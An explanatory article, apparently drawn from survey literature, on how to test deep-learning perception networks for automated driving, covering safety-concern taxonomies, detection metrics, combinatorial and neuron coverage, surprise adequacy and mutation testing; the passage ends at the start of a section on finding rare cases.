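# Testing perception networks for automated driving: open research questions and test setups that address safety concerns

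## What does a perception network do, and why is one held-out test set not enough?

A perception network is a deep neural network that finds and classifies objects, lanes or free space in data from a vehicle's cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). An automated vehicle uses the network's output to plan its path. To test the network, engineers run it on recorded or artificial inputs, compare its outputs with the correct ones, and decide whether the errors are few and harmless enough for public roads.

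Testing a perception network is harder than testing ordinary vehicle software, which programmers write to a specification and testers check against it. No one can specify what every pedestrian looks like to a camera in all clothing, postures and lighting, so developers train the network on examples instead, and testers have no such specification to check it against.

One argument for automated driving is safety. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, cites German figures for 2021 in which driver error made up 88.0% of the causes of accidents with injuries. But automation also brings failures that nobody would expect of a human driver. She mentions a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot, an assistance system, misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin.

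### Images in, boxes and classes out

The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a two-megapixel camera delivers six million numbers per frame. In pedestrian detection, the network turns them into a list of bounding boxes, upright rectangles around the people it has found, each with a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, car or person. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) covers only detailed outputs of this kind. It leaves out networks that give a whole image a single label, without the object locations that a vehicle also needs.

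Developers train the network on labelled data, meaning images on which people have drawn the correct boxes or marked the correct regions. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs come close to the labels. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) stress in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that the network learns correlations between pixels and labels, without any of the causal understanding that a person brings to a street scene.

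The collection that Gauerhof used for her own pedestrian detector holds 346 video clips with about 82,000 images from North America, Germany and Ukraine. They cover all seasons, day and night, and conditions including rain, snow and fog. Developers normally divide such a collection into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set for judging the result. They must hold back the test set during development because a network can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

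A good score on the held-back images carries over to the road only if a condition from statistical learning theory holds. Willers and colleagues state that the training data, the test data and the data the vehicle later encounters must all be independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every image comes from the same mix of conditions. "Independent" means that one image gives no information about which image comes next. Video almost always violates independence because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the score comes out too good when near-copies appear in both the training and test sets.

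The test set must also contain the right mix of driving conditions. To determine that mix, engineers start from the operational design domain (ODD), which the engineering society SAE defines as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. For example, an ODD might cover only motorways in daylight without snow. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish this verbal description from the distribution of the sensor data, which consists of the actual pixel values. Engineers can describe the ODD in words, at least coarsely, but can only sample the pixel values. A test set is representative if conditions occur in it as often as they do in the ODD.

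### Scoring the outputs

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the pedestrian counts as found. If the box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, and the result counts as both a false detection and a missed pedestrian.

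A matched box is a true positive (TP). A box without a matching label is a false positive (FP), and a label without a matching box is a false negative (FN). From these counts come the standard ratios:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the network's boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of labelled pedestrians that the network found;
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall.

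Take a test set with 1,000 labelled pedestrians. The network puts out 950 boxes, of which 900 match a label. That makes 900 true positives, 50 false positives and 100 false negatives, so precision is 900/950 or 94.7%, recall is 90% and the miss rate is 10%. (True negatives play no part, because nobody can count the places where a network rightly drew no box.)

A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, and a "ghost", an object the network detects that isn't there, can make the vehicle brake so suddenly that the car behind hits it, as Gauerhof notes. Developers can trade one kind of error against the other by changing the confidence threshold above which a detection counts. Lowering the threshold usually finds more pedestrians but also produces more ghosts. Mean average precision, the main metric on many detection benchmarks, summarizes the precision across all these thresholds as one value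 per object class, then averages those values over the classes.

Segmentation uses the same counts, but for pixels instead of boxes. The IoU for each class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), and the mean IoU is the average over all classes.

### From a weakness to a hazard

You can't tell from a miss rate of 10% why the network missed those 100 people, or whether a vehicle would have hit any of them. The car industry's standard for such questions is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers the harm a system can do when nothing in it has broken but its abilities fall short, as when a network overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed. The older ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a failed processor.

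Abrecht and colleagues apply that standard's cause-and-effect model to perception networks. The chain starts with a safety concern, which they define as the source of a weakness in the network (the standard calls such a weakness a "functional insufficiency"). The weakness stays latent until a triggering condition occurs in the scene or the sensor. The network then produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

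Their example is an intersection with a stop sign and an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to cause errors in neural networks. The safety concern is brittleness, which means that the output can change drastically even when the meaning of the scene stays the same. The patch (the triggering condition) makes the network miss the stop sign (the wrong output), so the vehicle does not stop (the hazardous behaviour).

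In a variant of the example without an attacker, the vehicle meets a type of stop sign that was absent from the training data, and the network fails to recognise it. Here the concern (the gap in the training data) is hard to separate from the trigger (the unfamiliar sign), since the sign is unfamiliar only because of that gap. A wrong output need not be dangerous, however. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the vehicle still stops.

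The chain matters to a tester because the same wrong output can have unrelated causes. A count of missed stop signs doesn't separate misses caused by a patch from those caused by an unfamiliar design, though the remedies differ. Training on adversarial patterns helps against patches but adds no new sign designs to the data. A test can reveal both weaknesses only if its inputs include both patches and unfamiliar sign designs.

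### The fourteen safety concerns

Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020. After discussions with safety and domain experts, Abrecht and colleagues reworked them into fourteen and grouped them by origin.

| Category | Safety concern | What can go wrong | Relation to the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability of the ODD | No description captures every relevant property of the road world | Split from "data distribution" |
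| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | The collected data leave out parts of the domain | Split from "data distribution" |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Seasons, fashions, new vehicles and ageing sensors change the inputs | Kept |
| Data preparation | Leakage in development | Information from the test data reaches the developers or the training set | Kept |
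| Data preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both the training and the test result | Kept |
| Data preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Over- or under-represented groups skew what the network learns | Split from "data distribution" |
| Data preparation | Domain mismatch | Development data come from another camera, region or a simulator | Split from "data distribution" |
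| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of loss function, architecture or data have side effects | New |
| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification | Confidence scores do not match the real chance of error | Extended |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Harmless changes in the input cause large changes in the output | Kept |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Nobody can trace how the network reached an output | Kept |
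| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The trained network does something other than what its developers wanted | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic evaluation | The metrics ignore how dangerous an error is | Extended |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions in rare cases | Nobody knows how the network behaves in the long tail of unusual situations | Kept |

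The list grew mostly because one entry was split into four. The first concern on the 2020 list was that the distribution of the data might be a poor approximation of the real world, and it was split because different people have to deal with its parts. For instance, a systems engineer describes the ODD, while a data engineer can handle a mismatch between cameras. The two new entries fill gaps that experts had pointed out. The earlier list treated the training process as a black box and did not cover the gap between what developers intend and what a network learns.

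Abrecht and colleagues accept that the concerns overlap, and they count a mitigation that works in the overlap towards every concern it touches. They limit the list to networks without memory or feedback loops that are trained on fully or partly labelled data. The list is based on expert discussion. It doesn't rank the concerns or show how often each one contributed to a real failure, so it works better as a checklist than as a guide to where the danger is greatest.

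### What an average leaves out

In the earlier example, the test set had 1,000 pedestrians and the network's recall was 90%. If 920 of the pedestrians appear in daylight and 80 at night, and the network finds 880 by day and 20 by night, its recall is 95.7% in daylight and 25% at night. A second network that finds 860 by day and 40 by night has the same overall recall, but it misses half of the pedestrians at night, while the first misses three quarters. The overall recall doesn't show this difference. Abrecht and colleagues use the term underspecification for the general problem that two networks can reach the same performance and have completely different, non-obvious weaknesses.

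Easy cases dominate such totals because they dominate the recordings. A test set full of large, unobstructed objects gives an unreliable estimate of performance in the field, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Some experimental evidence for this comes from stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. A survey paper that Gauerhof reprints in her dissertation describes work in which researchers varied known difficulties such as shiny, transparent or textureless surfaces. The algorithms that performed better on average were not necessarily better at handling those difficulties.

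Averages also weight all errors equally. Willers and colleagues imagine a car with automatic emergency braking that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to get there, so the miss is almost certainly harmless, yet common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. The average therefore makes this network look worse than it is. It can also make a network look better than it is, if that network detects everyone in the distance but misses a few people close by.

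Segmentation metrics distort results in another way, by weighting people according to their size in the image. If a nearby adult fills 50,000 pixels and a child further away fills 500, a network that labels the adult perfectly and misses the child entirely still reaches an IoU of 99% for the class "person" on that image. Safety engineers commonly calculate risk as how often a situation occurs (exposure) times how bad the outcome would be (severity). A representative test set accounts for exposure, but severity is included only if someone builds it into the metric.

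A test set can also miss some conditions entirely. Wheelchair users are rarer in recordings than people on foot, and electric scooters were missing from many datasets when they first appeared on the streets. Willers and colleagues consider it practically impossible to drive enough hours to capture all rare but critical situations by chance. Such scenes can be added on purpose, but they point out that a test set with hand-picked scenes no longer follows the distribution of the road, so its average no longer estimates how the network will perform there. This conflict between i.i.d. sampling and deliberate enrichment is probably the strongest argument for keeping more than one test set, with a representative sample for the estimate and separate collections for the scenes that the sample will hardly ever include.

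A tester could keep one very large test set and report the results by slice, such as pedestrians at night or pedestrians in rain. Abrecht and colleagues recommend slices, which would have exposed the weakness in the dark in the example above. However, a slice helps only if somebody thought of the condition, labelled it and has enough examples of it. A human tester cannot reliably list the hard cases in advance, because the network works on pixel values and scenes that are rare to a person are not necessarily difficult for it. An odd-looking van may cause it no trouble, while a familiar street in slightly unusual light may cause errors.

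### Inputs, oracles and adequacy

Researchers at Bosch took up these problems in a 2019 workshop paper, written to start a discussion between software testers, machine-learning researchers and computer-vision specialists. It offered open research questions and few answers. In 2021 they and three more colleagues followed it with a survey, *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, which Gauerhof, one of its six authors, reprints. They conclude that a perception network needs several diverse test sets, each with its own purpose. The ordinary held-out set remains the minimum because it is needed to measure even average performance, but in their assessment it addresses none of the safety concerns. They base their conclusion on a review of existing methods, and the survey contains no experiment that compares one test set with several.

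The survey divides the testing problem into three parts: test inputs, test oracles and test adequacy.

The part on inputs covers how to obtain relevant test data efficiently. Testers of ordinary software sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and try a few values from each. This is simple for a speed in km/h but fails for images, because no boundary in pixel values separates pictures with a pedestrian from those without one. The substitutes in the survey are small changes to existing images, systematic descriptions of the driving domain, and synthetic data.

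A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Perception relies on machine learning because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image, and a label gives it for only one. General requirements such as "a person should be detected" are hard to turn into rules that a machine can check, because the tester must decide how to treat a person who is half hidden behind a van or barely visible at the end of the road.

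A test set is adequate when it is good enough for its purpose. For conventional code, engineers measure what share of the program's branches their tests have executed. A network's behaviour depends on its learned weights, so engineers can test every line of its code and still learn almost nothing about how it handles fog.

In practice, inputs and oracles come as a pair. Shifting an image sideways creates a new input, which is useful only because the correct boxes must shift by the same amount. Measures of adequacy were less developed than either. In 2021 the group considered them to be at an early stage and saw no evidence yet that any of them worked.

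## How can the coverage of a test set be defined and measured?

Most attempts to measure the adequacy of a test set use some form of coverage. The tester lists a finite number of things the test set should include, and coverage is the share of them that it does include. For a perception network, these can be conditions in the driving domain, such as rain or darkness, or states inside the network, such as active neurons.

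### From a domain model to test images

Nobody can test a pedestrian detector on every combination of clothing, time of day, intersection and weather, because each new property multiplies the number of combinations. The standard solution in software testing is combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few properties at a time. Gladisch, Heinzemann and two colleagues at Bosch applied it to images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). Three of the four had also written the 2019 workshop paper on open questions.

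Their method has five steps:

1. Domain experts write a domain model, a table of scene properties with a few possible values for each. Computer-vision specialists can describe the visual properties and driver-assistance specialists the roads, and a commercial tool, SCODE-ANALYZER, joins the parts.
2. The experts add constraints, rules that exclude combinations that cannot occur or that lie outside the ODD.
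3. An open-source program called PICT computes a short list of test cases in which every permitted combination of values of any *t* properties occurs at least once. With *t* = 2, this is pairwise testing.
4. Each test case is only a row of values (day, dry street, cloudy sky, child and so on), so the testers still have to turn it into an image. They can render it in a simulator or send out a vehicle to record a matching scene.
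5. If the testers already have images, they describe them in the terms of the domain model and give them to PICT as "seeds". PICT then adds test cases only for the combinations that are still missing.

The resulting measure is:

t-wise coverage = (permitted combinations of t values that occur in the test set) / (all permitted combinations of t values)

The group's example comes from the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme. In it, a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car at an intersection with traffic lights. A domain expert described such scenes with ten properties: time of day (4 values); haze or fog (2); street condition (5); sky (3); rain (2); reflections on the road (2); shadows on the road (2); adult or child (2); pedestrian, jogger or cyclist (3); and contrast to the background (2). Multiplying these numbers gives 11,520 different scenes.

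The group then added the constraint that a wet or icy street always has reflections. Half of the 11,520 scenes have no reflections, and two of the five street conditions in that half are wet or icy, so the constraint removes 11,520 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 2,304 scenes and leaves 9,216.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer test cases. Time of day and street condition can combine in 4 × 5 = 20 ways, and rain and shadows in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. All 45 pairs of properties together have 323 combinations of values. The constraint removes the two combinations with a wet or icy street without reflections, which leaves 321. Each image has a value for all ten properties, so it covers 45 combinations, and PICT needed only 21 test cases to cover all 321. At least 20 are necessary because each combination of time of day and street condition needs its own image.

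Raising *t* makes the test set more thorough and much larger:

| Properties combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Test cases from PICT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Covering pairs of property values instead of all configurations reduces the number of test cases more as the model grows. Gladisch and colleagues also modelled roads and lanes with 15 properties, giving 1.8 trillion possible configurations. In less than a second, PICT generated 420 test cases that covered all 6,604 pairs.

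### Reusing old data and comparing with chance

The group already had eight scenarios for the pedestrian example, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). PICT added 15 test cases to cover the remaining pairs. This makes 23 test cases, compared with 21 in a set generated from scratch, but the testers have to produce only 15 new images.

Seeds also help when a property is found to be missing from the domain model. Gladisch and colleagues added road friction, with four values, to their road model. All 420 existing test cases implicitly had normal friction, so PICT had to add 63 more to cover the other three values. This is the worst case because the old data had no variety in the new property. When the group instead assigned friction values to the old test cases at random, nine of the ten trials needed no new test cases and the tenth needed one.

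To imitate untargeted data collection, the group drew test cases at random from the pedestrian model and repeated this 100 times for each size of test set. With 21 random test cases, about 28.5 pairs were missing. With 50, about 3.2 were missing, and with 100 the coverage was usually complete. Real driving would probably leave more pairs missing, because fog and ice are much rarer than dry daylight. In a model this small, random selection needs about five times as many images. That matters if each image needs a staged scene, but hardly at all if a fleet delivers thousands a day. The stronger argument for the method is that it shows which combinations are missing, so a team can plan its next test drive around them.

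### Measuring existing datasets

The same calculation can rate a dataset collected by someone else if its images carry descriptions such as "night" or "wet street". Public datasets mostly lacked such detailed descriptions, so Gladisch and colleagues used the pixel labels instead. They treated each label class as a property that is either present or absent, and counted a class as present if it filled at least 50 pixels.

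Cityscapes, a widely used collection of urban street scenes, has 34 classes, which form 561 pairs and 4 × 561 = 2,244 combinations. The 2,307 training images in the analysis covered 89.8% of these combinations, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. In principle, 13 well-chosen images could have covered them all. In A2D2, a larger dataset from Audi, 10,557 images covered 96.4% of 2,812 combinations.

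These percentages are less informative than they look because three of the Cityscapes classes never varied in the training data. The labels "ego vehicle" (the recording car itself) and "out of region of interest" were present in every image, and "licence plate" was absent from every image, although the streets were full of cars. A class that never varies leaves at least two of the four combinations with every other class empty. PICT therefore proposed new images without the recording car in view, which would add nothing to road safety. The three classes account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing combinations. Without them, coverage of the remaining 31 classes is about 98%.

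One gap in the validation set was real, because the set contained no tunnels. But even a perfect score would have shown only that every pair of object classes appears together somewhere in the set. It would not have shown whether the set covers darkness, rain, glare or a partly hidden child, because these are not object classes. Yet they were the reason for building a domain model.

### What full pairwise coverage leaves open

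A coverage score applies only to the properties listed in the domain model. The pedestrian model distinguishes adults, children, joggers and cyclists but not wheelchair users, so a test set can reach 100% without containing one. The score also depends on how each property is divided into values. "Night" includes both a brightly lit shopping street and an unlit road, and if the experts split it into two values, the score of the same images will probably drop. A percentage therefore means little without its domain model, and comparing two companies' percentages is even less informative. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 100% coverage of its parameter space after 1,880 simulated manoeuvres at a T-junction, but that space consists only of the car's speed, the time to collision and the friction of the road.

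Another weakness is that one image can stand for a whole combination, although images with the same values do not form an equivalence class. A network that misses a quarter of all joggers at night still passes a test with one such jogger three times out of four. With ten independent images for the combination, the chance that it passes all of them falls to about 6%. Gladisch and colleagues acknowledge that one variation in meaning may require many images, especially for training. Their aim was verification with individual tests, and they did not try to estimate an error rate. (How many images such an estimate needs is a matter of sample size.)

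*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) also describes the ODD as a product of properties and uses combinatorial testing to choose which subgroups to check. It turns the values of each chosen subgroup into a text prompt, and an image generator produces samples from that prompt. The tester therefore gets an average error for each subgroup, whereas PICT's list would give a single pass or fail. The method tests classifiers that give one label to a whole image, and its results depend on how faithfully the generator follows the prompt.

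Gladisch and colleagues justify covering only pairs of properties by citing case studies of spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors came from a single input property or a combination of two. This reasoning suits conventional programs, where a faulty branch usually depends on a condition with only a few variables. A neural network has no such branches, and each output depends on a large part of the image, so it might fail only when darkness, a wet street and low contrast occur together. Those three properties can combine in 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 ways. A set of 21 images can contain at most 21 of these combinations, so at least 19 remain untested even with full pairwise coverage. The group did not run a perception network on its test sets, so the paper has no evidence on how many properties usually interact when a network fails.

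When a network makes an error on a test image, testers cannot tell the cause from that image alone. The error could be caused by any of the image's 45 pairs of values, or by something else. To find the cause, testers would have to start from that image and vary its properties one at a time.

Pairwise coverage is still useful as a minimum requirement. It takes little effort to check and reveals gaps in the data, such as having no image of a child on a snowy street. But the score counts a rare, harmless pair the same as a common, deadly one, so some researchers weight the selection of images by risk.

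### Covering traffic scenes

A flat table of properties also can't easily represent relations between road users. A scene may contain two cars or twenty, and it often matters who is in front of whom. Later work has mostly tried to describe scenes in richer terms and measure coverage over those descriptions.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) arranges the properties in a tree. A logical formula at each branch decides whether the branch applies to a recorded scene, and the branches that apply determine the scene's class. Coverage is the share of possible classes that a set of test drives contains. The paper evaluates the method in a single case study on simulated urban traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures and calls for more general descriptions. It points to ontologies, which formally describe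 the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, as an increasingly popular alternative.

*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, combines two levels of coverage in one score. For each category *d*, such as the ODD, the interaction between road users or the type of risk, it calculates the share of possible values that occur in the test set, Cov_d. It then adds the pairwise coverage Cov_pair of selected categories:

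Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

The weights w_d add up to 1. The tester chooses α between 0 and 1, and this choice can change the score considerably. In the pedestrian example, five images are enough to include every individual value, but they contain at most 5 × 45 = 225 of the 321 pairs, or 70%. These five images could therefore score up to 85% with α = 0.5 and up to 97% with α = 0.9. Teams that use a combined score should also report its parts.

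*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that one follows the other, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction. To keep the graph small, the algorithm drops an edge if a short path already connects the two road users. In a row of three cars, for instance, the first and last need no direct edge.

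They then defined 18 small patterns by hand, from one car following another to arrangements of five vehicles at an intersection, and searched for these patterns in two datasets. One was a subset of Argoverse 2 with 17,000 scenes recorded in six American cities, and the other was a set of 2,050 scenes they generated with the driving simulator CARLA. Each scene lasted 11 seconds.

| Pattern or combination | Argoverse 2 (recorded) | CARLA (simulated) |
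|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection (the vehicle ahead leaves the lane) | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The simulated scenes contained too many simple situations and too few complicated ones. The simulated data also had gaps within a pattern that both datasets contained, in which one car follows another with a third car in the next lane. The third car hardly ever drove at 12 to 15 metres per second in the simulated data, although that speed was common in the recordings. A table that only records whether a neighbouring car is present would not show this gap.

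The hand-made patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so much of the traffic did not fit any of them. For such cases, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a second network that turns each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together and isolated ones stand out. The graphs describe where road users are and how they move, but not light, weather or clothing. They can show that a test set lacks intersection scenes in which a vehicle suddenly reveals whatever was in front of it (cut-outs), but not whether a camera would have had trouble with such a scene.

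### Counting active neurons

The alternative is to look inside the network. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, its activation. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to the share of program lines that a test executes. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a threshold *t* (no relation to the *t* of t-wise testing):

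neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. For example, suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. If one image produces the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, together they activate the first three neurons, so coverage is 75%. The argument for this measure is that a neuron no test has activated may produce behaviour that nobody has checked. In DeepXplore's experiments, all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

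A single threshold is crude, and researchers soon proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) formally defines the main ones. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of activations on the training data into *k* sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. Boundary coverage counts activations outside that range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer at least once. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that computes all of these, so measuring them is no longer the main obstacle.

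Surprise adequacy starts from a different idea, that a useful test input should make the network behave differently from how it behaved on the training data. The tester records the activations in one layer for every training image and again for the new input. Likelihood-based surprise is high if the new activations lie where the training activations are sparse. Distance-based surprise uses two distances between sets of activations:

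surprise = (distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the predicted class) / (distance from that example to the nearest example of another class)

Distances of 2 and 8 give a surprise of 0.25, so the input resembles familiar examples of its class. Distances of 12 and 8 give a surprise of 1.5, so the prediction is less trustworthy. To calculate a coverage score, the tester divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many contain at least one test input. An upper limit is meant to exclude irrelevant images, such as a picture of an apple, which would have a very high surprise value for a network that recognises traffic signs.

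### Do these scores go up when a test set finds more errors?

Early studies suggested that test sets with higher neuron coverage are more likely to detect wrong classifications. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) reports that the original work on neuron coverage found this link and that other studies confirmed it. Testers also used the coverage score to guide the creation of new images, including ones with synthetic rain and changed lighting for self-driving cars.

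*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the early experiments. In those experiments, coverage rose when researchers added adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, to an ordinary test set. But the additions also doubled the size of the set, which could itself have raised coverage. The group repeated the comparison with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. K-multisection coverage rose from 58.53% to 63.83% when they added 5,000 adversarial images, and to 64.50% when they added 5,000 more ordinary ones instead.

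They then ran experiments for more than six months, comparing test sets of equal size. The experiments covered nine pairs of a dataset and a network, including two networks that steer a car from camera images. For each pair and each method of creating adversarial images, they assembled 500 test sets with random shares of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and calculated how closely each coverage score followed the share of inputs that caused errors. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if there is no such relation and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

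The scores based on counting neurons correlated poorly with the share of adversarial images. Across the 29 combinations of network and attack method, the correlation for k-multisection coverage was at least moderate (0.4 or more) in only one case and negative in 13. Strong activation coverage was the best of these scores, with at least moderate correlation in five cases. For one of the steering networks, test sets with more artificially changed lighting had lower neuron coverage, with a correlation of −0.86. The results for the share of error-causing inputs were similar.

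Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, reaching at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs, including 0.96 for the same steering network and changed lighting. However, the measure is hard to use in a safety argument because the correlation depended heavily on the upper limit for surprise, a setting for which the group found no guidance. When they lowered this limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for one CIFAR-10 network and one attack fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

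Test sets with only ordinary images are the most relevant to driving, because most errors on the road will not come from an attacker. For these sets, 45 of 61 correlations were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in ordinary data, which made the test sets too similar. The explanation is plausible even for the networks that got about a third of their images wrong. Random samples of 1,000 images from the same pool would differ in their error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), which leaves little variation for any score to correlate with. This part of the study does not rule out a useful link, but it shows that testers cannot count on one.

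*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural images and could coincide with finding fewer faults.

Kim and colleagues criticise Neural Coverage, a newer score, published in 2023, that measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Its inventors had reported that it outperformed the older measures. Kim and colleagues show with a small example that adding tests can lower the score, which should never happen with a coverage measure. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

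The inventors had dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If +5 and −5 come first, all four inputs count and the score is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest score for the same images. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, although the score was meant to reflect all layers.

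They also object more generally that coverage and the ability to find faults are different things. A test set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it omits ordinary cases. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't answer the practical question of what a tester gains from higher coverage.

Kim and colleagues describe a method that compresses images into a small number of learned features and then applies combinatorial testing to those features. They report that the method's score correlated strongly with fault detection. The method does not need a hand-written domain model, but a missing combination of learned features may have no name, in which case nobody can send out a driver to record it.

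### Breaking the network on purpose

Mutation testing checks a test set more directly. The tester makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault into each, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. These copies are called mutants. A test set "kills" a mutant if at least one test produces a different result for the mutant than for the original. Some mutants behave exactly like the original despite the change, and no test can kill them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out if they can identify them:

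mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Researchers create mutants of neural networks by perturbing the weights, removing neurons or altering the training data. The method is appealing because it reveals specific gaps in a test set. For example, if a network trained without night images scores the same on the test set as the original network, the test set evidently does not detect weaknesses at night.

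Kim and colleagues used this approach to test a claim about Neural Coverage. They created 101 mutants of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with faults that imitate common mistakes by developers. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants. A version with small adversarial changes, too weak to alter the original network's predictions, killed 46. This result contradicts the assumption, made when Neural Coverage was proposed, that such a modified set must be weaker. The difference is only two mutants, though, so it is stronger evidence against that assumption than for either test set being better. The survival of 57 mutants under the ordinary test set may be more striking, even if some of them were equivalent.

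The value of mutation testing depends on the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that tests which catch simple artificial faults also catch complicated real ones. Studies have confirmed this for conventional software. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, points out that nobody has yet confirmed it for driving systems, where accidents can arise from the interaction of several components.

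He instead proposes putting the faults into the messages between components. A mutant might delete a detected obstacle from the perception network's output between seconds two and three of a simulated drive. A test scenario weakly kills the mutant if the steering or braking changes but the car stays safe, and strongly kills it if the mutant makes the car violate a safety rule. An adequate set of scenarios must strongly kill every mutant that affects the controls.

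This would connect test adequacy to danger on the road, which neither neuron counts nor pairs of scene properties do. It measures whether the driving scenarios are demanding enough to expose a missed obstacle, but a tester would still need images to find out when the network misses one. Shin's paper is a proposal without experiments, and he lists practical problems, including simulators that give slightly different results each time they run the same scene.

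### Which measure predicts failures on the road?

There is no settled way yet to define and measure the coverage of a test set. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies published since 2017 and lists the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. The experiments described above judged coverage by adversarial images, errors on public benchmarks or artificial faults. Most of the networks assigned a single label to a small image, and none had to find pedestrians in a street scene and draw boxes around them.

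To find out which coverage score best predicts a detector's errors in traffic, researchers would need many test sets of equal size with different coverage scores, several detectors that passed them, and a record of what those detectors later missed on the road. Probably only car makers have such records. An easier substitute would be to hold back the recordings from one city or one winter and check which score, measured on the remaining data, best predicts errors on the held-back recordings.

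Domain coverage has a practical advantage over neuron coverage for now, although neither has been shown to predict failures. Engineers can record a missing pair such as "child" and "icy street", but it is hard to say what they should record to activate a neuron that has never been active.

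## How can rare and difficult cases be found for testing?

A coverage score doesn't show which conditions belong on the tester's list or where to find images of them. Rare, difficult and critical images each require a different search, although engineers often use the three words interchangeably.

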